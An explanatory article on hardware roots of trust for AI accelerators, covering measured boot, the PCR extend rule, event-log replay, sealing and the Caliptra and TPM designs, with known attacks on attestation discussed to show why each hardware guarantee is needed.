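# Hardware roots of trust and protected registers for verifiable computation on AI accelerators

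## What a root of trust is and why AI accelerators need one

A hardware root of trust is the part of a chip that the rest of the chip relies on and cannot check. It usually consists of a small amount of unchangeable code, a secret key and a few reference values that the chip compares with whatever it loads later. On an AI accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Graphcore's IPUs), the root of trust lets someone far away check the chip's identity, what software it started with and, with substantial additional mechanisms, what it computed.

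The people who use accelerators often do not own them. Suppose a company rents an accelerator from a cloud operator to run a model it has trained. Before uploading anything secret, the company wants to know that the chip is real and that it runs approved firmware, the software on the chip's small processors that configures everything else. Afterwards, it wants to know that the answers came from the agreed computation and not from one that was cheaper for the operator to run. The operator can promise all of this, but customers no longer accept its word alone and expect continuous remote proof, according to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of the field's standards.

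In April 2024, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect to io.net, a network that pays people for lending out their graphics chips, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Users had learned to imitate the hardware to collect the rewards.

### Why software cannot settle the question

The simplest remedy is to have the accelerator report a hash of its firmware. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a public formula produces from any amount of data. Changing one bit of the data changes the hash, and finding other data with the same hash is infeasible. The company compares the reported hash with the hash of the approved firmware and goes ahead if they match.

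But some program on the accelerator has to compute that hash, and an operator who has replaced the firmware can replace the program too. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020), a literature review, describes the usual attack, in which the attacker saves a copy of the correct code, uses it to answer the check, and runs different code. A nonce, a fresh random number that the device must hash together with its code, prevents the attacker from reusing an old answer, but not from hashing a full clean copy with the new nonce. Researchers have designed schemes that work in software alone, but Banks and colleagues point out that these often assume the device communicates with no other machine during the check and is one network hop from the machine checking it. A rented accelerator in a data centre meets neither condition.

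Adding another checker beneath the first only moves the problem down a layer. A virus scanner relies on the operating system, which relies on the firmware that started it. LoJax, malware that became known in August 2018, lived in that firmware, so it survived reinstallation of the operating system, and scanners running above it did not detect it. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that an attacker who can exploit the firmware can most likely defeat its security controls in the same way.

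Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, put this dependence into a formula. Number the layers of a system upward from 0, the first code to run. Let I_i be true when layer i is intact, and let V_i(L_{i+1}) be true when layer i's check of the next layer succeeds. Then:

I_0 = True

I_{i+1} = I_i AND V_i(L_{i+1})

Each layer is intact if the layer below it is intact and that lower layer's check of it passes. The lowest layer has nothing below it to check it, so the designer must assume its integrity, I_0, and no check higher up can replace that assumption. The designer can only choose where to put the assumption and how small to make it. Hardware is the natural place because software cannot rewrite circuits.

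The code and circuits behind I_0 are the root of trust. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The Internet Engineering Task Force's reference model for this kind of checking, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is more precise. It applies the term to components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. The word "trust" therefore marks a gap in the evidence, which should be small. Making the root immutable has a drawback, since Bartock and colleagues note that nobody can then patch a mistake in it.

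An accelerator cannot safely rely on the root of trust in its host server, because its firmware often arrives from that server. *FAARM* (2025), a proposed defence for Arm's Mali GPUs, contrasts CPUs, which start from a protected chain of checks, with the microcontrollers inside GPUs, which typically accept whatever firmware the host loads without checking it. Malicious firmware on these microcontrollers could copy out protected data or quietly alter a model's outputs. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the security of Nvidia's H100, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found that the chip also receives part of its firmware from the host through unprotected memory, but a processor on the GPU checks the firmware for Nvidia's signature before running it.

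### The parts

Two kinds of storage make a root of trust hard to alter. The boot ROM is read-only memory that holds the first instructions a processor executes at power-on. The manufacturer fixes its contents when it makes the chip, so all chips of one design carry the same code. A fuse is a bit of storage that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Fuse values can differ from chip to chip, which makes them suitable for storing a device's own secret. *BOLT* (2025) outlines a general scheme for accelerators in which the chip stores the private key in fuses or boot ROM, and the manufacturer holds the matching public key.

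Those keys are used to make digital signatures. The private key turns a message into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device or firm. Its signer may need a certificate too, forming a certificate chain that ends in a root certificate. The root certificate's owner signs it for itself, and the checking party must accept it beforehand. On the H100, the chain has five certificates. Gu and colleagues report that the checking software replaces the root certificate that arrives with the chain with its own copy, since a compromised driver could have supplied a false one.

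The remote party therefore has to trust both the silicon where the boot sequence starts and the manufacturer's root certificate at the top of the certificate chain.

### Refusing, recording and reporting

Suppose the operator loads altered firmware onto the accelerator. What happens next depends on which of three mechanisms the chip has.

Secure boot prevents altered firmware from running by having each stage of start-up check the signature on the next stage and stop start-up if the signature is invalid. Measured boot lets altered firmware run, but only after the previous stage has hashed its code and stored the hash, called a measurement, in a protected register. The hardware lets software add to this register but not overwrite it. In remote attestation, an outside party sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs a report containing the nonce, its identity and its measurements. The outside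 party then compares the measurements with the values it expects.

People often confuse secure boot, measured boot and attestation, but the differences matter to the renting company. Secure boot protects the machine but gives a remote customer no information about it. It also accepts any firmware with a valid signature, which may include an old version with a known flaw. Measured boot reveals the old version, since its hash differs from the current one, but the record is useless if it stays on the chip. An attestation report has no effect until someone acts on it. The Trusted Computing Group says that security does not improve if the checking party only logs the results where nobody looks.

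In measured boot, each stage measures the next stage and never itself, for the same reason that the first remedy above failed. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a computer with start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The read-only code measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. The bootloader must not be able to change the measurement that the read-only code recorded. Nothing on the machine measures the read-only code, and the manufacturer vouches for it instead.

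### Three claims under one name

"Verifiable computation" can mean verifying that the device is what its seller says it is, that it started with particular software, or that it carried out a particular computation. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

To prove its identity, a chip signs a fresh nonce with a key that only it holds and that its maker has certified. The signature shows that a genuine chip is answering from somewhere, but not that this chip is the one doing the work. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* pointed out this weakness in PCs with security chips. The chip could support claims about a computer's software, but users had no standard way to establish trust in the chip of the particular machine in front of them. In what Parno named the cuckoo attack, malware on the machine forwards the user's questions to a genuine chip elsewhere that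 the attacker controls, and passes back its answers. In a data centre, one real accelerator could answer for a rack of others in the same way.

The measurements provide evidence about the software. An H100 report has 64 measurement records, which the verifying software compares with a list of allowed values that Nvidia publishes. A match shows that the chip loaded what Nvidia released, but not whether that firmware is any good. Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash only becomes meaningful once it is linked to something concrete, such as an audit or published code.

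Evidence of the computation itself is the hardest to get, and neither a certificate nor a boot measurement provides it. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz et al., 2026), written mostly by people at Nvidia, describes GPU attestation as a load-time check that gives no guarantee about what happens afterwards. The paper reproduces an attack on a GPU program that copies data into a fixed-size array. A large enough input makes the program write past the end of the array and over its return address, which lets the attacker choose where execution continues. The load-time check still passes because the code was unmodified when the GPU loaded it.

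Some attacks do not touch the GPU code at all. An attacker can swap one approved program for another, such as replacing an obstacle detector with a mismatched model that nearly always reports a clear path, or can change the number of threads, which alters the calculation. WarpGuard detects such attacks by tracing the execution path on both the CPU and the GPU. However, it is designed for robots and similar devices, and it assumes that the operating system and GPU driver are trustworthy. A customer who distrusts the cloud operator cannot assume that. The execution path also leaves out most of the numbers in the calculation, so a model with different weights of the same shape could follow the same path through the same code.

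Conversely, a customer who recomputes a sample of the answers on its own machine learns whether those answers are right but nothing about the chip that produced them.

### Who might falsify what

Most arrangements involve four parties: the chip maker, the owner or cloud operator, the customer, and the verifier, which checks the attestation report. In the roles that Birkholz and colleagues define, the maker is usually the "endorser", which vouches for the device, and also supplies the reference values. The customer is the "relying party", which acts on the verifier's result. One organisation can hold several roles.

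The operator has the most obvious motives to cheat. It might pass off a cheap chip as an expensive one, run firmware that lets it read the customer's model, or do less work than it bills for. It also has physical access to the chip, which allows attacks that a remote attacker can't carry out.

The maker could do more damage with less effort by issuing a certificate for a key that isn't in any chip, or by publishing reference values for firmware with a back door. Every check described so far would still succeed. Customers are protected by audits and by the maker having no reason to help the operator cheat, but this second protection is weakening as cloud providers design their own chips. The Trusted Computing Group says that separating the vendor from the operator makes collusion less likely, and customers lose that separation when one company is both.

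Attestation can also protect against the customer. In one use that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a manufacturer sells devices containing a secret machine-learning model, which the buyer might try to extract. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key to it, only after the device passes attestation. Similarly, a developer subject to a rule on AI development might want to misstate what it trained.

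A dishonest verifier could approve a bad device, so customers have reason to ask who runs the verifier. Honest errors are also expensive. According to the Trusted Computing Group, when a failed check can lead to a machine being scrapped, one wrong result may mean the loss of hardware worth millions.

### From the PC to the accelerator

The formula quoted earlier comes from AEGIS, a secure start-up design for the IBM PC that Arbaugh and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 1997. Others had already proposed secure start-up. Bennet Yee wanted a cryptographic coprocessor to take control of the machine first, which would have meant redesigning most computers. Paul Clark kept the operating system's start-up code on a removable card but left the firmware unchecked. Butler Lampson's model trusted the whole boot ROM. AEGIS trusted only a small section of the PC's start-up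 firmware and an inexpensive add-on board, and checked a signature on everything after that. When a check failed, the machine fetched a good copy of the failed component and restarted. Arbaugh and colleagues estimated that AEGIS would add about a sixth of a second to start-up on a 90 MHz Pentium.

AEGIS protected a computer for its owner. It assumed that an adversary would not replace the motherboard or its firmware, and it produced no report for outside parties.

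The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) added a signed report of a computer's start-up measurements. It was a cheap separate chip on the motherboard, with protected registers to hold the measurements and keys to sign them. A consortium of computer companies began work on it in 1999, and the first widely deployed version, 1.1b, came out in 2003. *History of the TPM*, a chapter of Arthur, Challener and Goldman's 2015 book, records that by 2005 commercial PCs without one were hard to find. The designers deliberately left resistance to physical attack to individual manufacturers. They also used a single hash function, SHA-1, throughout the design. After cryptographers published a significant attack on SHA-1 around 2005, work began on a successor, TPM 2.0, that could change algorithms.

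A TPM relies on another component to supply its measurements, as Birkholz and colleagues observe, so the first code that runs on the main processor is part of the root even if it is outside the TPM. Designers have since moved more of the root into processors. Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025) describes DICE, a later standard, as trusted computing distilled to its essence. Intel, AMD and Arm built trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. The approach has spread to accelerators, and *EnclaveX* (2026) lists Nvidia's H100 and later GPUs and Graphcore's IPUs among them.

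The H100 is partway through this move. Some boards carry a separate root-of-trust chip from Microchip. On those boards, both that chip and the boot ROM of a small processor inside the GPU check the processor's firmware before start-up continues. Much of the rest of the design is hard to see, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from driver code, patents and experiments. They found that Nvidia's own sources are inconsistent about which internal processor produces the attestation report, but they consider the discrepancy harmless because both processors lie inside the trusted boundary. Still, customers are relying on a part that few outsiders can examine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building compliance checks into AI hardware, suggests starting from the open designs OpenTitan and Caliptra instead.

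## How a protected register anchors later checks

Every check built on a root of trust ends by comparing two values, one of which must be stored where the software being checked cannot rewrite it. That value is kept in a protected register, which is on-chip storage whose contents can change only in ways the hardware permits. Some of these registers hold a fixed value, and others accumulate a history.

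A chip can check data against a fixed reference value by hashing the data before using it and proceeding only if the hash matches. The open root-of-trust design in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, for example, checks the keys that signed its firmware against hashes stored in fuses. Similarly, a single register could hold the top hash of a tree that covers all of a model's weights. The reference value stays short regardless of how much data it covers. But someone must know the correct hash before the check, and whoever legitimately replaces the data must replace the reference value too. The comparison also leaves no record, so a chip that rejected altered firmware nine times before accepting a good copy looks the same as one that started cleanly.

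An accumulating register doesn't need an expected value set in advance. Start-up software adds a measurement of each component in turn, and the register ends up holding one short value that represents the whole sequence. In the TPM, these registers are called platform configuration registers (PCRs). Most measurements are hashes of code, but the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), which specifies TPM 2.0, also allows a plain data value or an indication of who signed the code. The specification allows a computer to enter any state, including an insecure one, but requires the computer to report that state accurately.

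### The extend rule

Software changes a PCR through an operation called extend:

R_new = H(R_old || m)

Here R_old is the register's present value, m is the new measurement, H is a hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. Software names a PCR and supplies only the hash m, and the TPM does the calculation and stores the result (Osborn and Challener, 2013). No command lets software write a chosen value to the register.

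Caliptra enforces the same division of labour in its circuits. In the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, the hardware copies the register's old value into the start of the hash engine's input and locks those words so that the firmware cannot substitute a different value. The firmware then adds its own data and starts the engine, and the hardware copies the result back into the same register.

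A rule with small numbers makes it easier to see what such a register records. Replace the hash with

f(R, m) = (10R + 3m + 7) mod 97

where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. Start the register at 0, and let three firmware versions have the measurements A = 5, B = 9 and C = 8. Extending with A gives 0 + 15 + 7 = 22. Extending again with C gives 220 + 24 + 7 = 251, which leaves a remainder of 57.

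| Sequence | Register values | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 0 → 22 → 57 | 57 |
| C, then A | 0 → 31 → 41 | 41 |
| A, then B, then C | 0 → 22 → 60 → 49 | 49 |

The register's final value depends on the order of the extensions and on whether they include B, even though the first and last versions are the same either way. The register stays the same length however many times it is extended.

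Unfortunately, the toy rule is easy to cheat. Suppose B is malicious and is now running, so that the register holds 60. B's author would like the device to look as if it had gone straight from A to C, which would have left 57. B cannot write 57 into the register, but it can extend the register once more with any measurement its author likes. The author therefore solves

10 × 60 + 3m + 7 ≡ 57 (mod 97)

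and finds m = 43. To check, 600 + 129 + 7 = 736, which leaves a remainder of 57. B extends the register with 43 and presents a history consisting of A and C, and nothing in the register contradicts it. Under this rule every value is one extension away from every other, so the author could also have found 43 by trying all 97 possibilities.

A real register needs a rule that nobody can solve for m. Caliptra uses SHA-384, a hash function with a 384-bit output. Nobody knows a practical shortcut for finding an input that produces a chosen output, so an attacker has to guess. Each guess has a 1 in 2^384 chance of success, so the search takes about 4 × 10^115 attempts on average. At a billion billion guesses a second, this would take about 10^90 years. *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter in Arthur and Challener's book on the TPM, gives this one-way property as the reason nobody can remove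 a measurement.

Osborn and Challener treat the hash function as one-to-one, so that each register value stands for a unique sequence of extensions. This is not strictly true. With SHA-384, an extension hashes 768 bits, half from the old value and half from the measurement, down to 384, so many sequences must share each final value. A measurement that would hide B probably exists, and the register's security depends on nobody being able to find it.

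Someone who controls both histories has an easier task. A dishonest firmware maker could generate many variants of a harmless version and a harmful one until some pair left the same value in the register. With SHA-384 this takes around 2^192 attempts, which is far fewer than before but still infeasible. The registers of the older TPM 1.2 held 160-bit SHA-1 hashes, which are much weaker against this attack. In its threat model, CHIPS Alliance assumes that SHA-1 and any algorithm with less than 128 bits of strength provide no security.

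Timing matters as much as the hash function because each stage measures the next one before running it, so the register already contains B's measurement when B executes its first instruction. B can still add false entries after its own. For example, it could extend the register with C's measurement and keep running instead of starting C. The register would then represent the sequence A, B, C, but a verifier that distrusts B has no reason to believe any entry after B's. Extending the register with random values doesn't help B either, because the result matches no acceptable history.

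This assumes that the honest stages wrote to the register. A TPM can keep a separate bank of PCRs for each hash function, and under the Trusted Computing Group's rules, an extension that supplies only a SHA-1 hash leaves the SHA-256 bank unchanged. If the start-up firmware never fills a bank, malicious software can later write a false record of a clean start-up into it. Software could also forge a record if it could return the register to its starting value, so the hardware needs locks and strict reset rules.

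### Replaying the event log

A verifier that receives the number 49 from the toy device cannot work out from it which versions ran. The software that takes the measurements therefore keeps an event log, which lists the individual measurements in order. The verifier replays the log by starting from 0 and extending with each entry, then compares the result with the register value that the device has signed. If the log lists A, B, C, the replay gives 49, which matches the signed value and shows that the log is accurate. The verifier can then decide whether to accept each entry.

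The log can sit in ordinary memory where any program can edit it. If someone deletes B from the list, the replay gives 57 and no longer matches the register. Reordering, changing or adding entries also breaks the match. A forger would need to find a different list with the same final value, which SHA-384 makes infeasible. CHIPS Alliance calls the log "tamper evident by design" and deliberately leaves it unprotected, so Caliptra only has to guard the 48 bytes of each register.

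An attacker who can edit the log can still destroy it, leaving the verifier with a register value it may not recognise. The verifier should therefore treat a missing log as a failed check. It should also ignore anything in the log that was not hashed. If an entry pairs a measurement with an unhashed label, such as a version number, an attacker can change the label and the replayed log will still match the register, so the verifier has to look up the measurement instead of relying on the label.

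A machine that has not been tampered with can also fail the comparison. TPM 2.0 signs only a hash of the selected registers, because the full set of values might not fit in its reply, and software reads the values separately. If a selected register is extended between the signing and the reading, the values no longer match the hash. The Trusted Computing Group suggests reading the registers both before and after the signature, or comparing the signed hash with the values on the machine and repeating the request until they match.

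A verifier that knows the correct final value does not need the log. According to Nvidia's *TPM Reference Measurements*, Nvidia publishes PCR values for each software and firmware release of its systems, and the verifier compares them with those in the attestation. The published set includes only PCRs whose values stay the same across machines and configurations, because a PCR that varies has no single correct value to publish.

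Comparing final values works well for a fixed set of software but scales badly. Ten components with three acceptable versions each allow 3^10 = 59,049 correct final values, even when they always load in the same order. With a log, the verifier needs only thirty hashes, because it can check each entry separately.

A match shows only that the measured code is the same as the reference code, which may contain a flaw that nobody has noticed. After someone finds the flaw, the registers of affected machines continue to match until whoever maintains the reference values withdraws the old ones, so the check is only as reliable as the upkeep of a list stored outside the chip. If PCRs are missing from the published list, the verifier has to assess them from the log or ignore them, and they could reflect a setting that weakens one particular machine.

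### Caliptra's current and cumulative registers

Caliptra began in the Open Compute Project, an industry effort to share data-centre hardware designs. It is a small block that a chip maker builds into a larger chip, and CHIPS Alliance intends it for any device in a cloud platform, including accelerators. It starts in three stages. Code in the boot ROM launches the first mutable code (FMC), the earliest firmware that an update can replace. The FMC launches the runtime firmware, which handles requests from the rest of the chip.

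The design has 32 PCRs, each 384 bits long, the size of one SHA-384 hash. (One line of the hardware specification gives 512 bits, but its register map and the main specification both give 384.) CHIPS Alliance assigns them as follows.

| Register | Type | Code that extends it | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Current | ROM | FMC measurement and ROM settings |
| PCR1 | Cumulative | ROM | History of the same |
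| PCR2 | Current | FMC | Runtime firmware and its manifest |
| PCR3 | Cumulative | FMC | History of the same |
| PCR4 to PCR30 | Unspecified | Runtime firmware | Measurements that the rest of the chip asks it to add |
| PCR31 | Cumulative | ROM and runtime firmware | Measurements that the rest of the chip deposits during start-up and afterwards |

The ROM extends PCR0 four times. It first adds ten one-byte settings, including the state of the debug lock and whether protection against old firmware is switched off, then the hash of the vendor's public key, the hash of the owner's public key, and the hash of the FMC. Two chips with identical firmware therefore have different values in PCR0 if only one of them is open to debugging. A verifier that compared only firmware hashes would miss the open debug port, which can matter more than the firmware version.

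PCR31 exists partly because the rest of the chip may load code before Caliptra's firmware is running. Until then, the ROM can hold at most eight measurements. If the chip has more to deposit, CHIPS Alliance requires it to disable attestation until the next cold reset; otherwise, it would sign an incomplete record.

The division into current and cumulative registers deals with updates. Caliptra can replace its firmware while the machine keeps running, which its designers call a hitless update. After such an update, the current registers hold a measurement of the new firmware alone, while the cumulative registers add it to what they already held. With the toy rule, three devices that all run version C now would look like this:

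| Since power-on | Current register | Cumulative register |
|---|---|---|
| Started with C | 31 | 31 |
| Started with A, updated to C | 31 | 57 |
| Started with A, updated to B, then to C | 31 | 49 |

A verifier can identify the running firmware version from the current register without replaying the log. If the cumulative register has a different value, the firmware has changed since power-on, and the verifier needs the log to find out how.

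### A device that passed through version B

After a hitless update, the new firmware inherits memory from the version it replaced, so a vulnerability in version A might affect version B even though A no longer runs. CHIPS Alliance describes two devices of the same type, one updated from A to B to C without a restart and the other updated from A straight to C. If each device recorded only the version it started with and the version it runs now, both records would contain A and C. An owner who later learned of a vulnerability in B could not tell which device had been exposed.

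With PCR3, a remote verifier can find out whether a device has run B since power-on. It sends a nonce and gets back a chain of certificates, the value of PCR3, the event log and a signature over the nonce. The steps then run in this order:

1. The verifier checks from the certificates that the device is genuine.
2. It compares the FMC's measurement, which the ROM took, with a known good value. The FMC measures every version of the runtime firmware, so a bad FMC would make all later entries worthless.
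3. It checks the FMC's measurement of the firmware that is running now. If this is B, the verifier rejects the device.
4. It replays the log, compares the result with PCR3, and looks for B among the entries.
5. It checks the nonce, to make sure that the evidence is fresh.

The third step must come before the fourth because PCR3 reaches the verifier through the runtime firmware, which reads the register and puts its value into a certificate. If B were running, it could put a false value in the certificate. Once the verifier has established that A or C is running, it can presume that the value is correct.

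Suppose the device did run B and now runs C. Caliptra keeps some measurements of other components in ordinary on-chip memory, and CHIPS Alliance accepts that a malicious B could have altered those. But B could not have altered PCR3, where the FMC recorded B's measurement before launching it, so any log that omits B fails the replay.

CHIPS Alliance also holds that B could not have influenced how C behaves later. The memory passed from one version to the next contains only measurements, with no secrets or executable code. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because C still has to read that data, and a bug in the code that reads it could let B interfere with C. The designers can make such a bug unlikely, but a register cannot rule it out.

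If B appears in the log, the verifier has reason to distrust the measurements in ordinary memory too. Otherwise, it can go on to examine them.

The record covers only the time since the last cold boot. Caliptra's PCRs lose their contents without power, so a device that ran B yesterday and was off overnight starts today with an empty record, even though anything B wrote to permanent storage could still be there. To check what ran last month, the verifier would need to have collected signed reports at the time and kept them.

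The chip's other components have their own histories, which are harder to replay because each component can restart separately. Caliptra adds to a component's history at every restart, even when the firmware stays the same, but the verifier's log contains only the updates. The verifier uses a restart counter to work out the missing entries. Suppose the log lists A at count 0 and B at count 2, and the counter is now at 4. The component must have restarted once with A before the update and twice with B after it, so the verifier extends with A, A, B, B, B and compares the result with the recorded history.

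### Sealing a secret to a register

A register can also protect a secret without a remote verifier. In sealing, the TPM binds a secret to the values of selected PCRs and releases it only while they hold those values. Disk encryption is a common use (wolfSSL, *TPM 2.0 Sealing Policies with wolfTPM*, 2026). A company that keeps an encrypted model on a rented server could seal the decryption key to the server's approved start-up sequence. If someone started the server with altered firmware, the PCRs would take different values and the model would stay encrypted.

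Sealing reduces the history accumulated in the PCRs to a yes-or-no check. The TPM joins the selected PCR values, hashes them, and compares the result with the hash that the secret's owner required. It keeps no list of good and bad firmware and does not evaluate the firmware itself.

The TPM also cannot take back a secret it has released. If the software that received the secret is attacked an hour later, the attacker may get it too. Start-up code can at least limit which programs receive the secret by extending one of the PCRs with an arbitrary value after reading it. Programs that run later then cannot unseal the secret until the machine restarts. But any program with permission to extend a PCR can also spoil its value maliciously and lock out the legitimate user.

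A bigger practical difficulty is that legitimate updates change the PCRs, just as attacks do. wolfSSL lists firmware updates, kernel upgrades and bootloader patches as causes, and gives the example of a secret sealed to PCR 7 that the TPM will not release after an operating-system update. The TPM is working as designed, but an operator who patches a thousand servers could lose access to the disks on all of them.

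One remedy is to predict the new PCR values and seal the secret to them before restarting. Anyone who has the hashes of the new start-up sequence can do this because the extend rule is public. The prediction must use the history after the restart, which may differ from the present one even if the software is the same. In an example from CHIPS Alliance, a processor starts with microcode A and moves to B and then C without a restart, but loads C directly at the next cold boot. In the toy version, the register holds 49 before the restart and 31 after it, so a secret sealed to 49 becomes inaccessible even though C is running both times.

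Caliptra relies on an external device, such as a TPM, to seal secrets. It derives a key from the recorded history, so a different history gives a different key, and the external device releases the secret only if Caliptra lets the host use the right key. Before a restart, the host can have Caliptra simulate a history consisting of C alone and compute the resulting public key. The host then reseals the secret to that predicted key.

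The simulation does not work across a change to Caliptra's own firmware, because its keys also depend on a secret that differs between firmware images, and one image cannot access another's. The operator has to move Caliptra to the new image with a hitless update before running the simulation.

TPM 2.0 offers another remedy, called PolicyAuthorize, in which the owner binds the secret to a public key instead of particular PCR values. The TPM releases the secret if the owner has signed the current PCR values, so after an update the owner signs the new values and does not have to reseal the secret. This is easier to manage, but whoever holds the signing key can approve any firmware. The signature for an old version also remains valid after someone finds a flaw in that version, unless the owner has set up a way to revoke it.

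## What the hardware must guarantee about the register

The extend rule stops version B from erasing its own measurement only if B cannot change the register in any other way. The hash function cannot guarantee this, so the circuits around the register must, by controlling what can write to it, when it resets to zero and how its value gets into a signature.

We can work out what those circuits must do by removing one protection at a time and seeing what false report becomes possible. The toy device from the previous section has run A and is now running the malicious version B, so its register holds 60. To hide B, an attacker needs the device to report 57, the value the register would hold after A followed by C.

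### Writing and clearing

If software could write to the register directly, B could store 57 in it with one instruction. The hardware must therefore let software change the register only by extending it.

Caliptra keeps its PCRs in the PCR vault, which firmware can read but not write. The hardware performs each extension as described earlier, except for one step that CHIPS Alliance leaves to firmware. Before the hash engine's last pass, firmware sets a flag that makes the hardware copy the result back into the PCR. Malicious firmware could set the flag too early, but the result would still depend on the PCR's old value, which enters the engine with the first block of data. The stray 512-bit figure for a PCR's size, mentioned earlier, probably comes from the key vault, whose entries have sixteen 32-bit words, whereas a PCR has twelve.

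If B cannot write 57 but can reset the register to 0, B can then extend it with 5 and then with 8, taking it from 0 to 22 to 57. Both extensions are legitimate operations, and the final value matches that of an honest history.

Caliptra's firmware can clear a PCR by setting a control bit. The current registers need this because they start again at every hitless update. For a register that must keep its history, firmware sets a lock bit that disables clearing. The lock is sticky, meaning that firmware cannot release it and only a power cycle resets it. Trusted early code has to set the lock before any code that might be malicious starts, so the verifier has to know what that early code does to be sure that the lock is on.

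### Resetting

Every register has to return to zero at some point, or the record of one start-up would continue into the next. But the hardware must never reset the register without also removing the code that the register describes. If that code stayed in memory, B could extend the empty register with A and C. Removing the code but keeping the old record would do less harm, because the device would only report software that it no longer runs.

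This is difficult to guarantee because a chip can restart in several ways. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra ROM has separate procedures for cold, warm and update resets, and another for resets of unknown cause.

| Reset | What survives inside Caliptra | What the record has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Nothing | Start from zero |
| Warm | The firmware, and any register that only a power cycle resets | Stay as it is |
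| Firmware update | All memories and registers, since only the processor core restarts | Add the new firmware to the cumulative registers |

At a warm reset, the ROM saves time by not reloading the firmware, so it takes no new measurement. If the reset also cleared the PCRs to zero, no trusted code would restore their values. CHIPS Alliance accepts that a warm reset during start-up may leave Caliptra unusable until the next cold reset, and that one during a request may prevent it from using its production keys. Either outcome could take a machine out of service, but neither produces a false report.

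A TPM has its own processor and memory, so its state can fall out of step with the computer's. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) showed that this could happen when a computer went to sleep. In the S3 sleep state, main memory keeps its power and contents while most other parts switch off, so the computer has to save the TPM's state before sleeping and restore it on waking. If the save or restore fails, the TPM can wake with empty PCRs while the old operating system is still in memory. An attacker can then fill the PCRs with the measurements of a clean start-up, and remote attestation and sealed secrets will both rely on those forged measurements.

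The sleep weakness came from the TPM 2.0 specification. NIST's *CVE-2018-6622 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes it to "a certain realistic interpretation of an obscure portion" of the text and says it affects every firmware maker that read the text that way. Han and colleagues also forged PCRs through a programming error in tboot, a widely used program that starts a measured environment with the help of Intel processors.

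A software patch can fix tboot. The sleep weakness was slower to fix because each kind of hardware needed its own firmware patch, and Han and colleagues expected those patches to take a long time to reach users. Meanwhile, owners could test their machines with kkamagui's *Napper*, a tool from the same research. Later versions also check Intel's firmware TPMs and look for another sleep weakness that the researchers presented in 2019.

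If an accelerator's PCRs are on the same chip as its processors, there are fewer ways to reset one without the other. But parts of data-centre chips can be restarted separately to avoid downtime, so each kind of partial restart needs to be checked for whether it resets one without the other.

### Measuring the code that will run

Code must be measured before it runs, or B could submit C's measurement in place of its own. The code must also stay unchanged between measurement and execution.

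A flaw in version 2.1 of Caliptra's ROM broke this second condition. According to *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)*, a 2026 entry in the OSV database of software vulnerabilities, the ROM could verify a firmware update in memory that another controller on the chip could reach, and only then load it into Caliptra's own memory. An attacker who had already taken over that controller could alter the firmware between the two steps. The altered code would then run, but attestation would still report the hash of the original.

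In this case the PCR vault could meet all its guarantees and still contain the hash of firmware that never ran. It is safer to first copy the firmware into memory that nothing else can write to, then hash the copy. Alternatively, the ROM can refuse any firmware that lies outside a protected area. Neither fix helps chips already built with the faulty ROM, because its code can't be updated.

### Measurements from the rest of the chip

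The chip's own ROM may need to set the chip's clocks or apply a patch stored in fuses before Caliptra's firmware is running. If such a setting or patch affects security, the chip's ROM must deposit a measurement of it with Caliptra's ROM, which has room for only eight measurements.

Suppose a chip has room to record eight items but loads nine, and the ninth is malicious. The ninth runs without a record. The event log lists eight items, the replay matches the register, and the signature is valid, so a verifier sees the same evidence it would see from an honest chip that had loaded only eight. Disabling attestation in this case, as CHIPS Alliance requires, prevents the verifier from mistaking one chip for the other.

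Recording the ninth item later, once there is space, would not help, because by then the malicious code has run and could have changed its own measurement or the code that loaded after it. Only a cold reset removes both the unrecorded code and its effects on the chip's working memory, so attestation has to stay off until that reset. A chip maker with more than eight early items could avoid the problem by hashing several of them together and depositing a single measurement.

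The limit constrains only a chip that follows the rules. Caliptra can count the deposits it receives, but it cannot detect an item that the chip loads without making a deposit, or verify that a deposit is true. Suppose the firmware that loads the next component launches B, whose measurement is 9, but submits C's measurement, 8. With A already recorded, the register goes from 22 to 57. The signed report is then false, even though the hardware performed every step correctly.

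No protection on the register can close this gap, because the false information comes from outside it. The CHIPS Alliance's threat table lists both manipulated measurements from the surrounding chip and measurements that an attacker alters in transit to Caliptra, but leaves the mitigation blank for each.

The main defence is the chain of measurements. An earlier stage has measured the loader, so a verifier that recognises the loader's hash can look up whether that loader submits accurate measurements. The earlier stage needs the same justification, and so on down to the chip's ROM, which nothing measures. The chain protects against a loader written to submit false measurements, but not against an attacker who takes control of the loader after it has been measured.

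Revision 2.0 of the design, which CHIPS Alliance dates to July 2025, narrows the gap with a subsystem mode, in which Caliptra itself receives and checks the firmware for the controller that loads everything else. That controller then fetches the remaining firmware and requests Caliptra's authorisation for each piece. However, the 2026 ROM flaw affected this mode, and the attack began from a compromised controller.

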